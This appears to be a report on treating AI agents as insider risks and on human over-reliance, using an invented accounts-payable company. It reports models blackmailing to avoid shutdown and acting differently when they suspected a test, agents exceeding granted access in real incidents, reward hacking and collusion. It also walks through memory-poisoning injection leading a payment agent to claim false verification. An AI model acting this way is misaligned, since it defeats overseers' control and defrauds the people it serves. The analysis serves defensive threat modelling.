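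The scenario was contrived, in that the researchers placed the threat and the means of blackmail close together and left the model few other ways to prevent the shutdown. Anthropic acknowledged this and said it knew of no such behaviour in real use. Because the researchers built the scenario to produce blackmail, a company cannot use the 96% rate to estimate how often its own email agent would try it.

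The models may also have responded to signs that the situation was a test. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in about 55% of runs where it wrote that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of runs where it wrote that the scenario was a test. One reading is that artificial tests understate what a model would do in a real situation, but the comparison relies on what the model wrote, which may not reflect what caused its behaviour.

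Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the rates are historical. The 2026 incidents are more useful for a threat model because the agents acted on real systems. They also suggest looking for a different trigger, since nobody had threatened to shut down the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and most of them had received a task they could not complete honestly.

### Microsoft's argument and the replies

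Microsoft made the broadest case for treating agents as insiders in October 2026, when it announced products for supervising them. Business Today quotes Hayete Gallot, who runs the company's security business, as writing that "frontier models [the most capable ones available], regardless of their origin, cannot be trusted".

Gallot calls AI agents "agentic insiders", though she denies that models are inherently malicious. She says developers train them to get results, which often leads to reward hacking, and do not optimise them for an organisation's norms or judgement. She adds that companies frequently give agents more permissions than they need, and that agents may collude with one another without an attacker's help.

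Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had made the comparison earlier in an essay, *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*. Spider's Web's *Microsoft* (2026), a Polish account of the essay, stresses that the comparison rests on access and fallibility, since anyone or anything competent enough to work in important systems can make a mistake there or fall under an attacker's control. Nadim Abdo, another Microsoft executive, draws the practical conclusion in TechRadar's *Microsoft admits 'frontier models can't be trusted'*: "We should not ask a model to be its own security authority." Permissions and the power to stop an agent belong in software the model cannot change.

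Microsoft sells the controls, so it profits if customers accept this argument. Windows Central's *New Microsoft guidance warns that “trusted” AI agents carry serious security* raises another objection, that Microsoft proposes to have AI agents watch other AI agents. If no frontier model deserves trust, a supervising agent built on one doesn't either. Microsoft's answer is to surround the models with controls that always behave the same way. That is reasonable for actions a database can block, such as changing a supplier's record, but weaker where someone has to judge whether a summary is true.

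Cosgrove (2026), in *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*, argues that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. On this view, a company should focus on fixing permissions that were already too broad. By contrast, Schuett (2026), in *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem*, takes the Hugging Face break-in as evidence that traditional controls are not enough for software that can improvise.

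The disagreement is about how much harm would remain if every agent had only the access it needed. In the Replit case, probably very little, because the agent could not have deleted the live database without access that allowed deletion. The Medicare and Hugging Face cases fit Cosgrove's view less well, since the agents gained access that nobody had given them. Tighter isolation would still have helped, but OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents in the Hugging Face case and had failed.

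At the invented company, replacing the finance manager's access token would remove the risk to the payroll files. It would not prevent the agent from writing a false summary or matching an invoice to the wrong order, because the agent needs permission to write summaries and match invoices. A threat model that covers only the agent's access would therefore omit both risks.

Official insider-threat guidance does not clearly settle whether an agent counts as an insider. In the FedScoop article, Barlet reports that the 2026 *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) emphasises preventing people from exploiting authorised access, and that CISA now pays more attention to access control. He applies these ideas to agents himself and quotes no passage in which CISA calls an agent an insider, so his article is not evidence that CISA supports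 Microsoft's label.

### A survey of security chiefs

Many companies have adopted the label anyway. The security vendor Trellix surveyed 600 chief information security officers at companies with more than 1,000 employees. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* reports that 78% included AI agents and machine identities in their definition of insider risk, and 95% linked an AI agent or another autonomous system to an insider incident at their company in the previous 12 months.

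The 95% figure is easy to misuse because it includes any linked incident, however minor, and "autonomous system" covers more than agents built on language models. A link could mean that an attacker hijacked the agent, an employee misused it or the agent made a mistake unprompted. These are different threats with different remedies. In the DTEX survey a year earlier, only a minority of organisations used agents daily. Agents have spread since then and the two samples differ, but Trellix's broad wording probably explains part of the gap.

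The survey's breakdown by cause is more informative. Among the 587 companies with any insider incident, respondents attributed an average of 43% of incidents to careless or accidental acts by employees and other trusted users, 29% to deliberate abuse by those people, and 28% to AI or autonomous systems. Respondents thus blamed people for most incidents, even in a survey from a vendor with a reason to stress the danger from agents. However, 63% of respondents said they could not see well enough how employees use AI tools.

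Respondents estimated that it takes about seven hours to detect an insider incident and another eight to respond. If the accounts-payable agent began making the same mistake on every invoice, it would get a whole day's 200 payments wrong in seven working hours.

### Where the comparison with an employee fails

Many controls for insiders carry over to agents. A company can give an agent its own account, limit what that account can open, log the agent's activity and cut off its access. But insider-threat programmes also depend on facts about people that do not apply to software.

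**Motive.** Managers learn to look for employees with a grievance, debts or an offer from a competitor. An agent has no private life to examine, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face drew their reasons from the task and from one another's messages. The security team should therefore look at what the agent's instructions reward and which tasks it cannot complete. A long honest record is evidence of an employee's character, but an agent's record applies to a particular model, set of tools and kind of task, so part of it no longer applies if the provider replaces the model.

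**Deterrence.** Most employees who consider stealing know that they could lose their job or go to prison. The Hugging Face agents wrote that their actions might be unauthorised but continued anyway. Instructions can still change an agent's behaviour, as they did in Anthropic's experiments, but they are only input to the model and carry no threat of punishment. The company therefore has to block unacceptable actions in the systems the agent uses. For example, the supplier database must reject unapproved changes to bank details.

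A person has to answer for what an agent does, because a company cannot discipline an agent or take it to court as it can an employee. In the Trellix survey, 92% of security chiefs said their accountability for insider incidents had grown in the past year, and 69% worried about their own liability. A security chief who did not choose the agent's task or tools should not be held responsible by default. At the invented company, the head of accounts payable should answer for the agent's payments, even though the log records them under the finance manager's name.

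Companies often require two employees to approve a large payment because two people are unlikely to make the same mistake or accept the same bribe. Two agents built on the same model may well make the same mistake. If the purchasing agent wrongly accepts a claim on a supplier's form, the accounts-payable agent could accept it for the same reason. The company can count a clerk's phone call to the supplier as an independent check, but it needs to do separate testing before it counts a second agent's agreement that way.

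## How people come to over-trust an agent, and how that is exploited

Phoning the supplier is a strong check on a new bank account, but the clerk has to decide to call. The accounts-payable agent's summary gives the clerk no reason to, because it states that the details are already correct. People accept statements like this for several reasons, including a long queue of work and the confident wording of the summary. A threat model should separate these reasons, because a company can shorten a queue much more easily than it can change how readers respond to confident prose.

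### Why people accept a wrong output

When people rely on an agent, errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the agent didn't flag, are harder to notice than errors of commission, because the agent also selects what they see. Suppose the accounts-payable agent files a supplier's credit note as a duplicate and never mentions it. (This and the other examples about the company are invented.) The company pays too much, but the clerk had no summary to doubt, and an auditor reviewing the clerk's approvals would find nothing wrong with them.

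Fluent wording removes a cue that people normally use to spot uncertainty. An employee who isn't sure about an account number will often hesitate or admit it, but a language model can present fabricated content as confidently as facts. Ibrahim and colleagues add that current models cannot reliably express how uncertain they are. Models also imitate the style of experts, with citations and neatly structured answers. In one instance, lawyers submitted a court brief without realising that a model had invented six of the cases cited in it.

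*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) summarises earlier research in which explanations increased over-reliance, except where checking the output was easy compared with doing the task. If the agent writes "account number matches the one on page 2", the clerk can look at page 2. "Details are consistent with the supplier's history" also sounds like a reason, but it gives the clerk nothing specific to check.

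Each summary that turns out to be correct strengthens the clerk's habit of trusting the next one. Suppose the clerk has approved 3,000 payments in fifteen working days and no one has reported a problem. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to about 5% when *p* is 3/*n*. This record is therefore still compatible with one failure in a thousand, or about one bad payment a week. The evidence may be even weaker, because a supplier can take weeks to chase a missing payment, and nobody has checked some of the payments counted as successes. A good record on ordinary invoices is also weak evidence of how the agent will handle one that an attacker has prepared.

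Time pressure can lead even a sceptical clerk to rely on the agent. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that when a task demands more attention than people have, they may accept a model's output without proper verification. With two minutes for each payment, the clerk can't phone every supplier, and the quickest way to choose whom to call is to use the agent's summaries.

People also attribute human qualities to software that talks. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024) describes an online experiment in which 2,165 participants in the United States used a simulated language model. The researchers varied whether it answered in text alone or in both speech and text, and whether it called itself "I" or "the system". Participants attributed more human qualities to it when it spoke. This gives companies some reason to think about the voice they give an agent, but finding an agent human-like does not mean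 someone would approve a payment on its word.

Finally, when several people could deal with a problem, each may do less about it, and sometimes nobody acts. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. Suppose a careful clerk working alone would miss one false account in five. A second employee who checked just as carefully and independently would reduce that to one in 25. But if each relaxes because of the other and misses half, together they would miss one in four, which is worse than one careful clerk alone. An agent may have the same effect as a colleague. For example, the clerk may assume that the agent has checked the account, the head of accounts payable may assume that the clerk has, and the agent's developers may rely on the human approval step to catch errors.

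### How large the effect is

The clearest figures come from medicine, where researchers can compare a decision with a known answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 trained pathology experts. Each expert estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of stained tissue, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI system's prediction. In both rounds, half of the images had a time limit.

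Rosbach and colleagues counted a case as automation bias only when a wrong AI prediction led an expert to abandon a correct first estimate. They found a rate of about 7%. The experts still performed better overall with the AI than without it, so a hospital that removed the system to avoid these errors would probably make more errors of other kinds.

The measure comes from a 2012 systematic review of automation bias in healthcare by Goddard and colleagues. According to Rosbach and colleagues, its studies found rates of 6% to 11% across several medical specialties. They also cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera for the estimate that wrong advice from a decision-support system makes an incorrect clinical judgement 26% more likely. If that is a relative increase, as the wording suggests, a clinician who would make ten errors in a hundred cases without advice would make 12 or 13 with wrong advice.

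These effects are not directly comparable with the larger one in Skitka's flight experiment, in which participants followed about four of six wrong directives. The 7% excludes errors of omission and cases in which the expert was already wrong. The pathologists had also formed their own view of each image before they saw the AI's. The clerk usually has no view of a supplier's bank details before reading the agent's summary, so neither figure can be applied directly to the clerk.

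Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent among the pathologists, but it made their errors larger when they followed the AI's wrong advice. They also relied more on the AI when time was short. More experienced pathologists relied on it less. Those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, so a clerk's confidence is not good evidence that the clerk is checking the agent's work.

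Pathologists estimating a percentage can also move part of the way towards the AI's answer. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

The weight a person gives to advice can be measured from 0, if they ignore it, to 1, if they adopt it completely. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which the average weight given to outside advice was about 0.3, and a study of general practitioners using AI to assess cancer risk in which it was 0.54. In their own experiment, they used a related statistical model and found that the AI's prediction influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate.

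This matters for the invented company's treasurer, who reads the agent's weekly total but doesn't approve anything. Suppose she expects payments of £180,000 and the agent reports £140,000. If she gave the agent's figure a weight of 0.54, she would plan for £158,400. If her first estimate was right, she would be £21,600 short, even though she had not fully believed the agent. It is reasonable to give about half the weight to advice that is independent and honest, so she may not have been careless.

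The pathology experiment tested a small group online on one task, and results elsewhere vary much more. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compared 37 studies of people working with AI on data analysis and decisions. Some found that people trusted the AI over their own judgement, while others found little or no automation bias. Even among specialists given one recommendation to accept or reject, one study found the bias and another did not.

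Ziadeh and Knoche attribute many such contradictions to poorly described tasks and too little testing with the people who would use the system. Expertise may still help because specialists can often decide from the raw data. A clerk who has paid the same packaging supplier for ten years might recognise the old account number, but a temporary replacement could not. But people who have adjusted a system themselves may over-trust it because they mistake its output for their own knowledge. At the invented company, this could happen to the head of accounts payable, who chose the rules for matching invoices.

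Incident counts don't show how large the effect is either. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models label 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and counted an entry only when all three agreed that it involved over-reliance. The number of such reports rose between 2015 and 2025 as companies deployed more AI, while their share of the total stayed steady. But the entries cover all kinds of AI, and nobody knows how many times people relied on the same systems without harm. A company should therefore treat its own clerk's error rate as unknown until it has tested the clerk.

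### How an attacker uses the clerk's trust

The Agentic Top 10 (OWASP, 2025) lists this problem as ASI09, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation. Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the list, explains that agents present confident summaries, validations or recommendations that appear authoritative, and that an attacker can exploit this by planting misleading information. The agent repeats the information to its user, who then approves something unsafe or fraudulent. The attacker's methods include deception, emotional manipulation and "fake explainability", which is a convincing explanation that has no real basis.

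In his example of the finance operator who approves a fraudulent supplier payment, a poisoned memory entry leads the assistant to claim that "policy requirements were verified". Here is how that could happen to the accounts-payable clerk.

On Monday, an outsider posing as a furniture supplier emails the invoice mailbox with a new account number and claims that the account has passed the company's supplier validation. The agent stores this as a note. On Thursday, the real supplier sends an invoice for £2,750. The agent retrieves the note, proposes the new account and queues the payment with the summary "Validation complete: invoice matches order, bank details verified under supplier policy."

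The clerk is careful and opens the invoice. The amount, order number and address are correct because the invoice is real. The account number is the supplier's old one, which should reveal the fraud. But the clerk has just read in the summary that the bank details are verified, and compares only the amount. The summary leaves out who verified the details, when, and against which record, so the clerk may assume a colleague phoned the supplier.

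Asking the agent for its reasons might make things worse. The model would generate its answer from the same note and could add a plausible date or a policy number. The clerk would then have two reassuring statements but still only one source, the outsider's email. An attacker could also add emotional pressure by writing that the supplier will stop deliveries that afternoon, and the agent might include the deadline in its summary.

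After the fraud, the payment log shows that the clerk approved a payment to the wrong account. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI09* calls the agent an untraceable influence, because a person performs the final action that auditors can see. PointGuard AI sells security for AI systems, and its claim holds only if the company keeps poor records. If the company stores each summary with the approval, an investigator can see what the clerk saw and search the agent's memory for the source.

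An attacker can also forge the approval request, so that a person thinks they are allowing one action while the system carries out another.

SC Media reports OWASP's warning that agents can manipulate people as effectively as people manipulate machines, by exploiting respect for authority and "perceived expertise". The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), gives some reason to take this seriously, because AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content in experiments on influence. But the clerk's situation differs from those experiments, because an attacker doesn't need to change the clerk's mind. Approving payments is already the clerk's job and the easiest thing to do. Persuasion matters more when someone starts out opposed, as when a clerk has already rejected the new account and receives a second, more detailed request.

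### Three threats behind the same summary

The clerk could see "bank details verified" on the screen for three different reasons, and each needs a different repair. An attacker may be using the agent to reach the clerk. The agent may generate a false statement without any outside prompting. Or the agent may accurately report what its tools returned, although that information is wrong. These are invented examples of each:

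| Threat | What happened | What the records would show | What to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker speaks through the agent | An outsider's email claimed that the account had passed validation | The claim first appears in text from outside the company, and no tool checked it | The route from outsiders' text into summaries and memory |
| The agent misleads unprompted | The model wrote that a colleague had phoned the supplier, but nobody had | No outsider made the claim, and no tool result supports it | The way the software produces the summary |
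| The agent is honest but wrong | An employee typed two digits in the wrong order when setting up the supplier | The summary agrees exactly with the supplier database | The supplier's record, and the process for creating new ones |

An investigator can look for the source of a suspect statement in an agent's summary by tracing it backwards. If a tool result supports the statement, the investigator should check the tool and its data. If none does, the investigator should search for the claim in the emails, attachments and stored notes in the model's input. An attacker may have planted false data in the database itself, so a matching tool result shows that the agent reported the data accurately but doesn't rule out fraud.

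OWASP's ASI09 fits the first threat best. Sotiropoulos introduces the entry as what happens when users over-trust an agent's recommendations or explanations, but his definition begins with attackers who exploit that trust. A team that follows the definition closely could leave unplanned false summaries out of its threat model. When Sotiropoulos and colleagues announced the list, they also described explanations that misled people into approving harmful actions, without mentioning an attacker, so OWASP's own material allows the entry to be read with or without one.

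The other two threats fit more clearly on OWASP's separate list of risks for applications built on language models. Its 2025 edition has an entry, Misinformation (LLM09), for false but credible outputs that mislead users and can lead to security breaches or legal liability. OWASP has since issued a 2026 edition, so a team should check the current numbering before citing the entry. At the invented company, the team could record all three threats under one heading about the clerk's reliance, as long as each has its own cause and action.

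An agent can mislead people unprompted without intending to deceive them. According to Sotiropoulos's slides, an OpenAI paper found that an emphasis on supplying answers makes fabrication worse. Requiring an agent to fill in a line about bank details on every summary creates that emphasis, even when the agent has no information about them.

### How reliance passes along a chain

The clerk relies on the accounts-payable agent, which relies on the purchasing agent's "verified supplier" status, which is based on a form the supplier filled in.

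Liu and Gao tested one link of such a chain by measuring how much language models rely on another program's output. Developers increasingly use a model to look for security flaws in code with the help of a static analyser, which examines code without running it. Liu and Gao took 916 pairs of C or C++ functions, each with a version containing a known vulnerability and the repaired version. They ran 16,572 audits with eleven model configurations from four Chinese vendors, and changed only the analyser's notes that accompanied the code.

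Some notes were true. Others were false assurances that a vulnerable function contained a safety check. One of these described a line as a check for negative numbers, when the line only returned an error code. The rest were false warnings that a repaired function still lacked the check. A model could have detected any of the false notes by reading the function it was given.

The models often rejected false alarms but not false assurances. One DeepSeek model detected 75% of the vulnerable functions when given true notes, but 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. In a later test of seven other models, detection fell by 13 to 19 percentage points for four of them. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy. They raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy on repaired functions from 67% to 79%, apparently because an alarm drew the model to the relevant line, where it found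 the check.

Some models label nearly everything vulnerable, so a false alarm has little room to change their answers. Liu and Gao therefore also measured how far each kind of false note moved the verdicts towards its own claim:

assurance shift = P(safe, given a false assurance) − P(safe, given true notes)

alarm shift = P(vulnerable, given a false alarm) − P(vulnerable, given true notes)

asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

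The asymmetry would be zero if a model treated both kinds of false note as equally credible. Across the seven further models, it averaged +0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24). Liu and Gao wrote down this prediction before running the seven models, but no outside party recorded the date.

Telling the models to be sceptical did not reliably help. The most promising instruction worked on the first set of functions and failed on the next. Having the model check each note against the code in a separate step, then showing it which notes had failed, worked better. This recovered 12 percentage points of accuracy for one model, but the gain for a second model was smaller and could have been chance.

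This is only limited evidence about an invoice. The models saw single functions without the rest of the program, the researchers wrote the false notes themselves, and false assurances did not mislead two of the first four configurations. Related studies that Liu and Gao cite also have conflicting results. In one, attackers who kept refining the descriptions attached to code changes hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from AI reviewers. Another, with 100 samples, found no significant effect of misleading code comments on the most capable models.

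The direction of the effect is still worrying for the invented company, because a "verified supplier" status is an assurance. If the accounts-payable agent behaves like the models in the study, it will check most closely the suppliers that the purchasing agent has marked as doubtful, and least closely those wrongly marked as safe, which is the group an attacker would prefer to be in.

A series of checks may add little protection when each one relies on the last. Suppose, with invented figures, that the purchasing agent wrongly verifies one false form in ten, the accounts-payable agent accepts 95% of those, and the clerk approves 90% of the forms accepted. About 8.6% of the false forms then lead to a payment, compared with 10% if the first check were the only one. If all three had checked the claim independently and each had let through one in ten, the figure would be 0.1%.

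### Distrust as a risk

Too little trust can also cost the company money. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people may stop relying on a system after seeing it make mistakes. Ziadeh and Knoche note that overloaded users may either accept everything an AI recommends or avoid using it, and that researchers do not yet know why users do one rather than the other. Adding more warnings to reduce over-reliance could therefore lead users to do either.

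Liu and Gao cite several studies in which false positives were a main reason why developers ignored or abandoned static analysers. An agent's warnings can cause the same problem. Suppose a company receives 1,000 invoices a week, one of them fraudulent, and its accounts-payable agent flags 90% of frauds but also 5% of genuine invoices (these figures are invented). The clerk would get about 50 false warnings a week and, on average, slightly less than one true one. After a month of phoning suppliers who confirm their details and complain about the delay, most clerks would stop phoning.

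The same clerk can trust the agent's assurances too much and also ignore its warnings, and both habits lead the clerk to click "approve". A survey that asks employees how much they trust the agent overall could miss this problem, because it would average the excess trust with the lack of trust and might report that trust was about right. The threat model should therefore record the clerk's response to assurances and to warnings as separate entries.

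Distrust may also drive people to tools the company doesn't control. A buyer who finds the agent's notices of mismatched invoices unreliable might paste the invoices into a personal chatbot for a second opinion, which would send suppliers' prices and bank details to an outside service. Blocking the chatbot would stop this leak, but the buyer would still lack reliable notices and would probably look for another workaround.

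## How security teams are extending their work to cover reliance on AI

Security teams are used to jobs like blocking the buyer's chatbot, but not to finding out why the buyer distrusts the agent's notices or why the clerk believes its summaries. Several security functions have begun to take on such questions. The evidence on this work ranges from incident records to vendors' marketing.

### Application security and OWASP's lists

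Application security teams look for software flaws that an attacker could exploit, and many use OWASP's lists as a checklist. OWASP (2023) listed over-reliance ninth among ten risks for applications built on language models. The entry covered "systems or people" that depend on a model without oversight, which includes programs that act on a wrong answer as well as people who believe one. In one example from the full entry, OWASP's *LLM09*, a developer trusts a model's suggestion of a code package that does not exist and ends up installing a malicious one.

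In the 2025 list, OWASP replaced this entry with Misinformation and reduced over-reliance to "a related issue" within it, which moved the emphasis from what the reader does to what the model produces. *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* also explains how an attacker could cause the package problem on purpose. The attacker questions popular coding assistants, notes which invented package names come up often, and publishes malicious packages under those names. Developers who follow the assistants' suggestions then install the malicious packages.

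The Agentic Top 10 of December 2025 split the old entry in two. ASI09 covers people who trust an agent too much, mainly where an attacker exploits that trust. ASI08, Cascading Failures, covers systems that trust one another. Sotiropoulos and colleagues illustrate it with false signals that do more damage as they pass through automated pipelines.

In August 2026, OWASP published another list for language-model applications, which it describes as grounded in thousands of real incidents (OWASP, 2026). According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) by Invicti, which sells application security testing, Misinformation rose from ninth place to seventh (LLM07:2026), and over-reliance still has no entry of its own. Invicti attributes this result to OWASP's scoring, which gave a vote among practitioners three-quarters of the weight and a set of 7,714 incidents one quarter. Practitioners ranked Misinformation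 near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident data, the widest gap on the list.

The incidents came from public vulnerability databases, which record reported flaws, not how often people acted on a wrong answer. Ranking risks by the same data would have dropped prompt injection from the top ten. OWASP attributes that to good defences, which is plausible, but it also means that incident counts alone can't rank risks. Still, false output appears often in security records, and practitioners may be underestimating it.

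### Awareness training

Awareness training has long centred on phishing. Trainers send staff a simulated phishing email, count how many click the link, and give those people more instruction. Security vendors now sell a broader service called human risk management, which combines training with data on what each employee does, including which AI tools they use.

A promotional article in ITWeb extends the idea to agents. In its example, 400 employees receive a message in the chief executive's name at two in the morning, asking them to review a document. The chief executive may have written it, or an intruder may be using an agent with the executive's credentials. Because employees can't tell which from the wording, the article recommends software that compares the message with the sender's normal behaviour. It also claims that 98% of organisations have unapproved AI tools in use and that only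 18.5% of employees know their employer's AI policy. Both figures are best treated as sales claims, because the article doesn't explain how they were obtained.

OWASP's 2025 entry advises companies to teach users to verify a model's output independently, with examples from their own field, and to train reviewers to avoid over-reliance. Independent verification is harder to teach than spotting phishing, because a phishing email usually contains something odd, while the clerk's false summary looks like a true one. The clerk has to learn to compare the summary with another source even when nothing seems wrong.

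It is also harder to tell whether the training worked. Trainers count clicks in a phishing drill, but for AI output many companies count only who finished the course. In *The Amplifier Effect*, Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues (2026) rated 13 compliance tools on whether they measure changes in behaviour after training. Eight got the lowest rating, for recording only completion, and the other five rated no higher than "light". Kekatos and colleagues recommend measuring behaviour before and after a course.

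Skitka's flight experiment showed that people can know a system may be wrong and still accept its errors. A company should therefore ask a training vendor for a trial that counted how many false outputs people accepted, ideally with an untrained group for comparison. Small trials can mislead. If, to use invented figures, the clerk approved 12 of 20 false test invoices before a course and 8 of 20 after it, the difference could easily be chance.

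### Security operations

Security operations teams watch for intrusions and respond to them. Analysts used to do most of the interpretation themselves, but an agent can now sort the alerts, explain what happened and propose or carry out a response. The team therefore has to decide how far to trust the agent's account of an attack.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published advice on using AI agents on 24 July, eight days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. It expects agents to be a "powerful force multiplier" for defenders, but advises organisations to start with clearly defined, lower-risk uses and add autonomy only as they gain confidence. It also recommends that people approve high-impact actions and that organisations be able to reverse what an agent has done.

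The Australian Signals Directorate's guide *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* lists over-reliance and "oversight fatigue" among the risks. It recommends that agents act alone only when the action is narrow, approved in advance and reversible. It also advises buyers to ask vendors how they prevent automation bias among analysts. The guide is expert advice and includes no measurements of how often analysts follow a wrong alert.

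The guide describes a platform that filters alerts for analysts, and an organisation that gradually gains confidence in the platform's ability to suppress false ones. This scenario calls for more caution than the guide gives it, because analysts never see a true alert that the platform suppresses. Someone therefore has to examine a sample of the suppressed alerts.

False alerts can do serious damage when several systems accept them. The following sequence at the accounts-payable company is invented:

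1. The accounts-payable agent works through a backlog at three in the morning and reads 200 purchase orders. A detection agent reports that an intruder has probably stolen its account.
2. Another agent, which ranks incidents, finds the alert and a ticket that software created from it. It counts them as two pieces of evidence and marks the incident critical.
3. A response agent disables the account and the finance manager's access token, so payments stop reaching the queue.
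4. Monitoring software reports the stoppage. The ranking agent treats this as a sign that the intruder is damaging the payment system.
5. The response agent disconnects the supplier database. By morning the company can't pay anyone, although nobody has attacked it.

All the later evidence came from the original alert or from the response to it. Under the Directorate's advice, the response agent could have suspended the account briefly, but a person would have had to approve disconnecting the database. That person might have approved it anyway after seeing three consistent reports. The incident record should therefore show where each report came from, so an analyst can see that all three began with one alert.

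The ITWeb article favours a "remediate-first, alert-second" model, in which software stops an action before anyone reviews it. This is much easier to justify when the software suspends one account, which an analyst can restore in a minute, than when it disconnects a database that the whole company uses.

### Compliance

Compliance staff collect evidence that a company meets its legal and contractual obligations. Much of that evidence is the company's own answers to questionnaires, and the questionnaires for several sets of rules contain similar questions. Compliance platforms save work by copying one answer to all the questions it seems to fit, and some use AI to suggest which questions match or to draft the answers.

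Kekatos and colleagues studied how copying answers between linked questions can spread a mistake. They examined the code of two EU-funded platforms they work on, CYBERFORT and CYBER-BRIDGE, which serve small companies. When a user saves an answer, the platform copies it and its evidence to every question linked to the first, directly or through other questions, without asking the user to confirm each copy. If the user accepts an AI suggestion that two questions match, later answers spread to more questions.

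They estimate the number of claims that rest on one answer as

A ≈ 1 + *k* × (*F* − 1)

where *F* is the number of sets of rules and *k* is the average number of matching questions in each of the others. With four sets of rules and three matches in each, one answer supports about ten claims. Kekatos and colleagues call the result an upper bound because real platforms may contain fewer links. But since *k* is an average, an answer to an unusually well-connected question could exceed it.

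In the worked example, a user answers "yes" to a question about known vulnerabilities and attaches a scanner's report. The platform copies the answer and the report to three more questions under European cybersecurity rules and an international standard. If the scan covered only one of the product's three components, all four answers are wrong.

The study also rates the 13 tools on six features, such as whether each copied answer needs its own sign-off and whether data from working systems can contradict what a user claims. The two EU-funded platforms have the lowest average scores, although one commercial product has the same overall grade after rounding. Kekatos and colleagues inspected only their own platforms directly and rated the other 11 from public information.

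Kekatos and colleagues have not yet measured how users behave. They plan to analyse records from 43 small companies with 109 users, for example by checking how quickly people accept favourable answers and whether AI assistance changes what they answer. So far, their study shows that one wrong answer can become many false claims, but not how often this happens.

The accounts-payable company could end up recording the clerk's over-reliance as compliance. In another invented example, a questionnaire asks whether a person verifies changes to suppliers' bank details. The compliance officer answers "yes" and attaches the log of the clerk's approvals, and the platform copies both to nine other questions. The log shows only that the clerk clicked "approve", which doesn't prove that the clerk checked anything. Kekatos and colleagues recommend that users confirm each copy that would change an existing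 answer or fill in a mandatory one, which would at least give the officer a reason to look again.

### Threat modelling and the competence shadow

Threat modellers can over-rely on AI too. Tools such as ASTRIDE can produce a list of possible threats from a diagram in minutes, and a team may be tempted to start from that list.

In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) argues that an AI's first draft narrows what analysts look for. He writes about safety engineering, in which analysts search for ways a robot or vehicle could hurt someone. Threat modelling is a similar search, with no complete list of answers to check against. Siddique describes four effects and gives each an illustrative value for the share of the analyst's ability that remains.

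| Effect | How it could arise for the accounts-payable agent | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The draft sets the scope | It lists attacks on software, so nobody thinks of the treasurer | 0.8 |
| Checking crowds out searching | The team spends most of the meeting correcting the listed threats | 0.3 |
| People doubt what the AI did not find | An analyst thinks of the clerk's workload but drops it because the draft leaves it out | 0.7 |
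| Managers allow less time | The draft took minutes, so the team gets three days instead of five | 0.6 |

Siddique multiplies the four values, which gives about 0.10. He then supposes that the AI alone would find 65% of the problems and an analyst alone 85%. The analyst who reviews the AI's draft keeps only a tenth of the usual ability to find what the AI missed, so together they find

0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85 ≈ 0.68

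or 68%, which is worse than the analyst alone. By his formula, the AI would have to find about 84% of the problems by itself before reviewing its draft did as well as working without it. (Siddique gives 74%, which appears to be an arithmetical error.)

He compares this with three other ways of working. If the AI only formats documents and looks up standards, the result is 84%. If three analysts and the AI work separately and then combine their lists, it is 88%. If one analyst makes a list first and then asks the AI what is missing, it is 90%.

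These percentages rest on values that Siddique chose and nobody has measured in real safety work. The comparison also favours having the analyst go first, because it leaves out the effect of time pressure on that method, which Siddique acknowledges. If the analyst loses the same 40% of the time, Siddique's formula gives about 67%, no better than reviewing the AI's draft. On Siddique's assumptions, protecting the team's time matters as much as the order of work.

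Some experimental evidence supports the general concern. Siddique cites a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. He also cites a test of four leading models on a standard hazard analysis, where only 19% to 37% of the scenarios they produced made sense. Neither study tested whether a draft stops people from thinking of other threats.

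A security team can follow the easy part of the advice even if it doesn't accept the numbers. Each member can write down threats to the accounts-payable agent before anyone opens the AI's list, and the team can record in the final threat model who or what first suggested each one. If every threat came from the AI, the team has probably only edited the AI's draft.

### Whether this is security work

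A security manager could object that none of this belongs to security. A clerk's manager should deal with the clerk's wrong payment approvals, and an agent's developers should fix its wrong summaries. Security staff can't shorten the clerk's queue, and a team that investigated every false output would have less time for intruders. The practitioners who ranked Misinformation near the bottom of OWASP's 2026 list may have reasoned this way.

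Reliance on AI can be a security problem as well as a quality problem. For example, an attacker can publish a malicious package under a name that an AI assistant has invented. The attack works because developers install what the assistant suggests. The attacker doesn't break into the company or tamper with the model, so a search for flaws in either would find nothing. A quality team might notice that some suggested packages do not exist, but it would not normally consider who could profit from publishing them.

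The clerk's approval is also a security control, so the security team needs to know whether it works, as with a firewall.

The objection is more convincing about remedies, because the people who run accounts payable decide whether to add staff, shorten the queue or improve the summary. It is also right that OWASP's boundary is very wide. The 2025 Misinformation entry includes a company sued because its medical chatbot gives patients poor information, with no attacker involved. Clinical safety staff are better placed than a security team to prevent that. The security team's job is to find out which false outputs would defeat a control and how likely people are to accept them.

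### Assigning an owner

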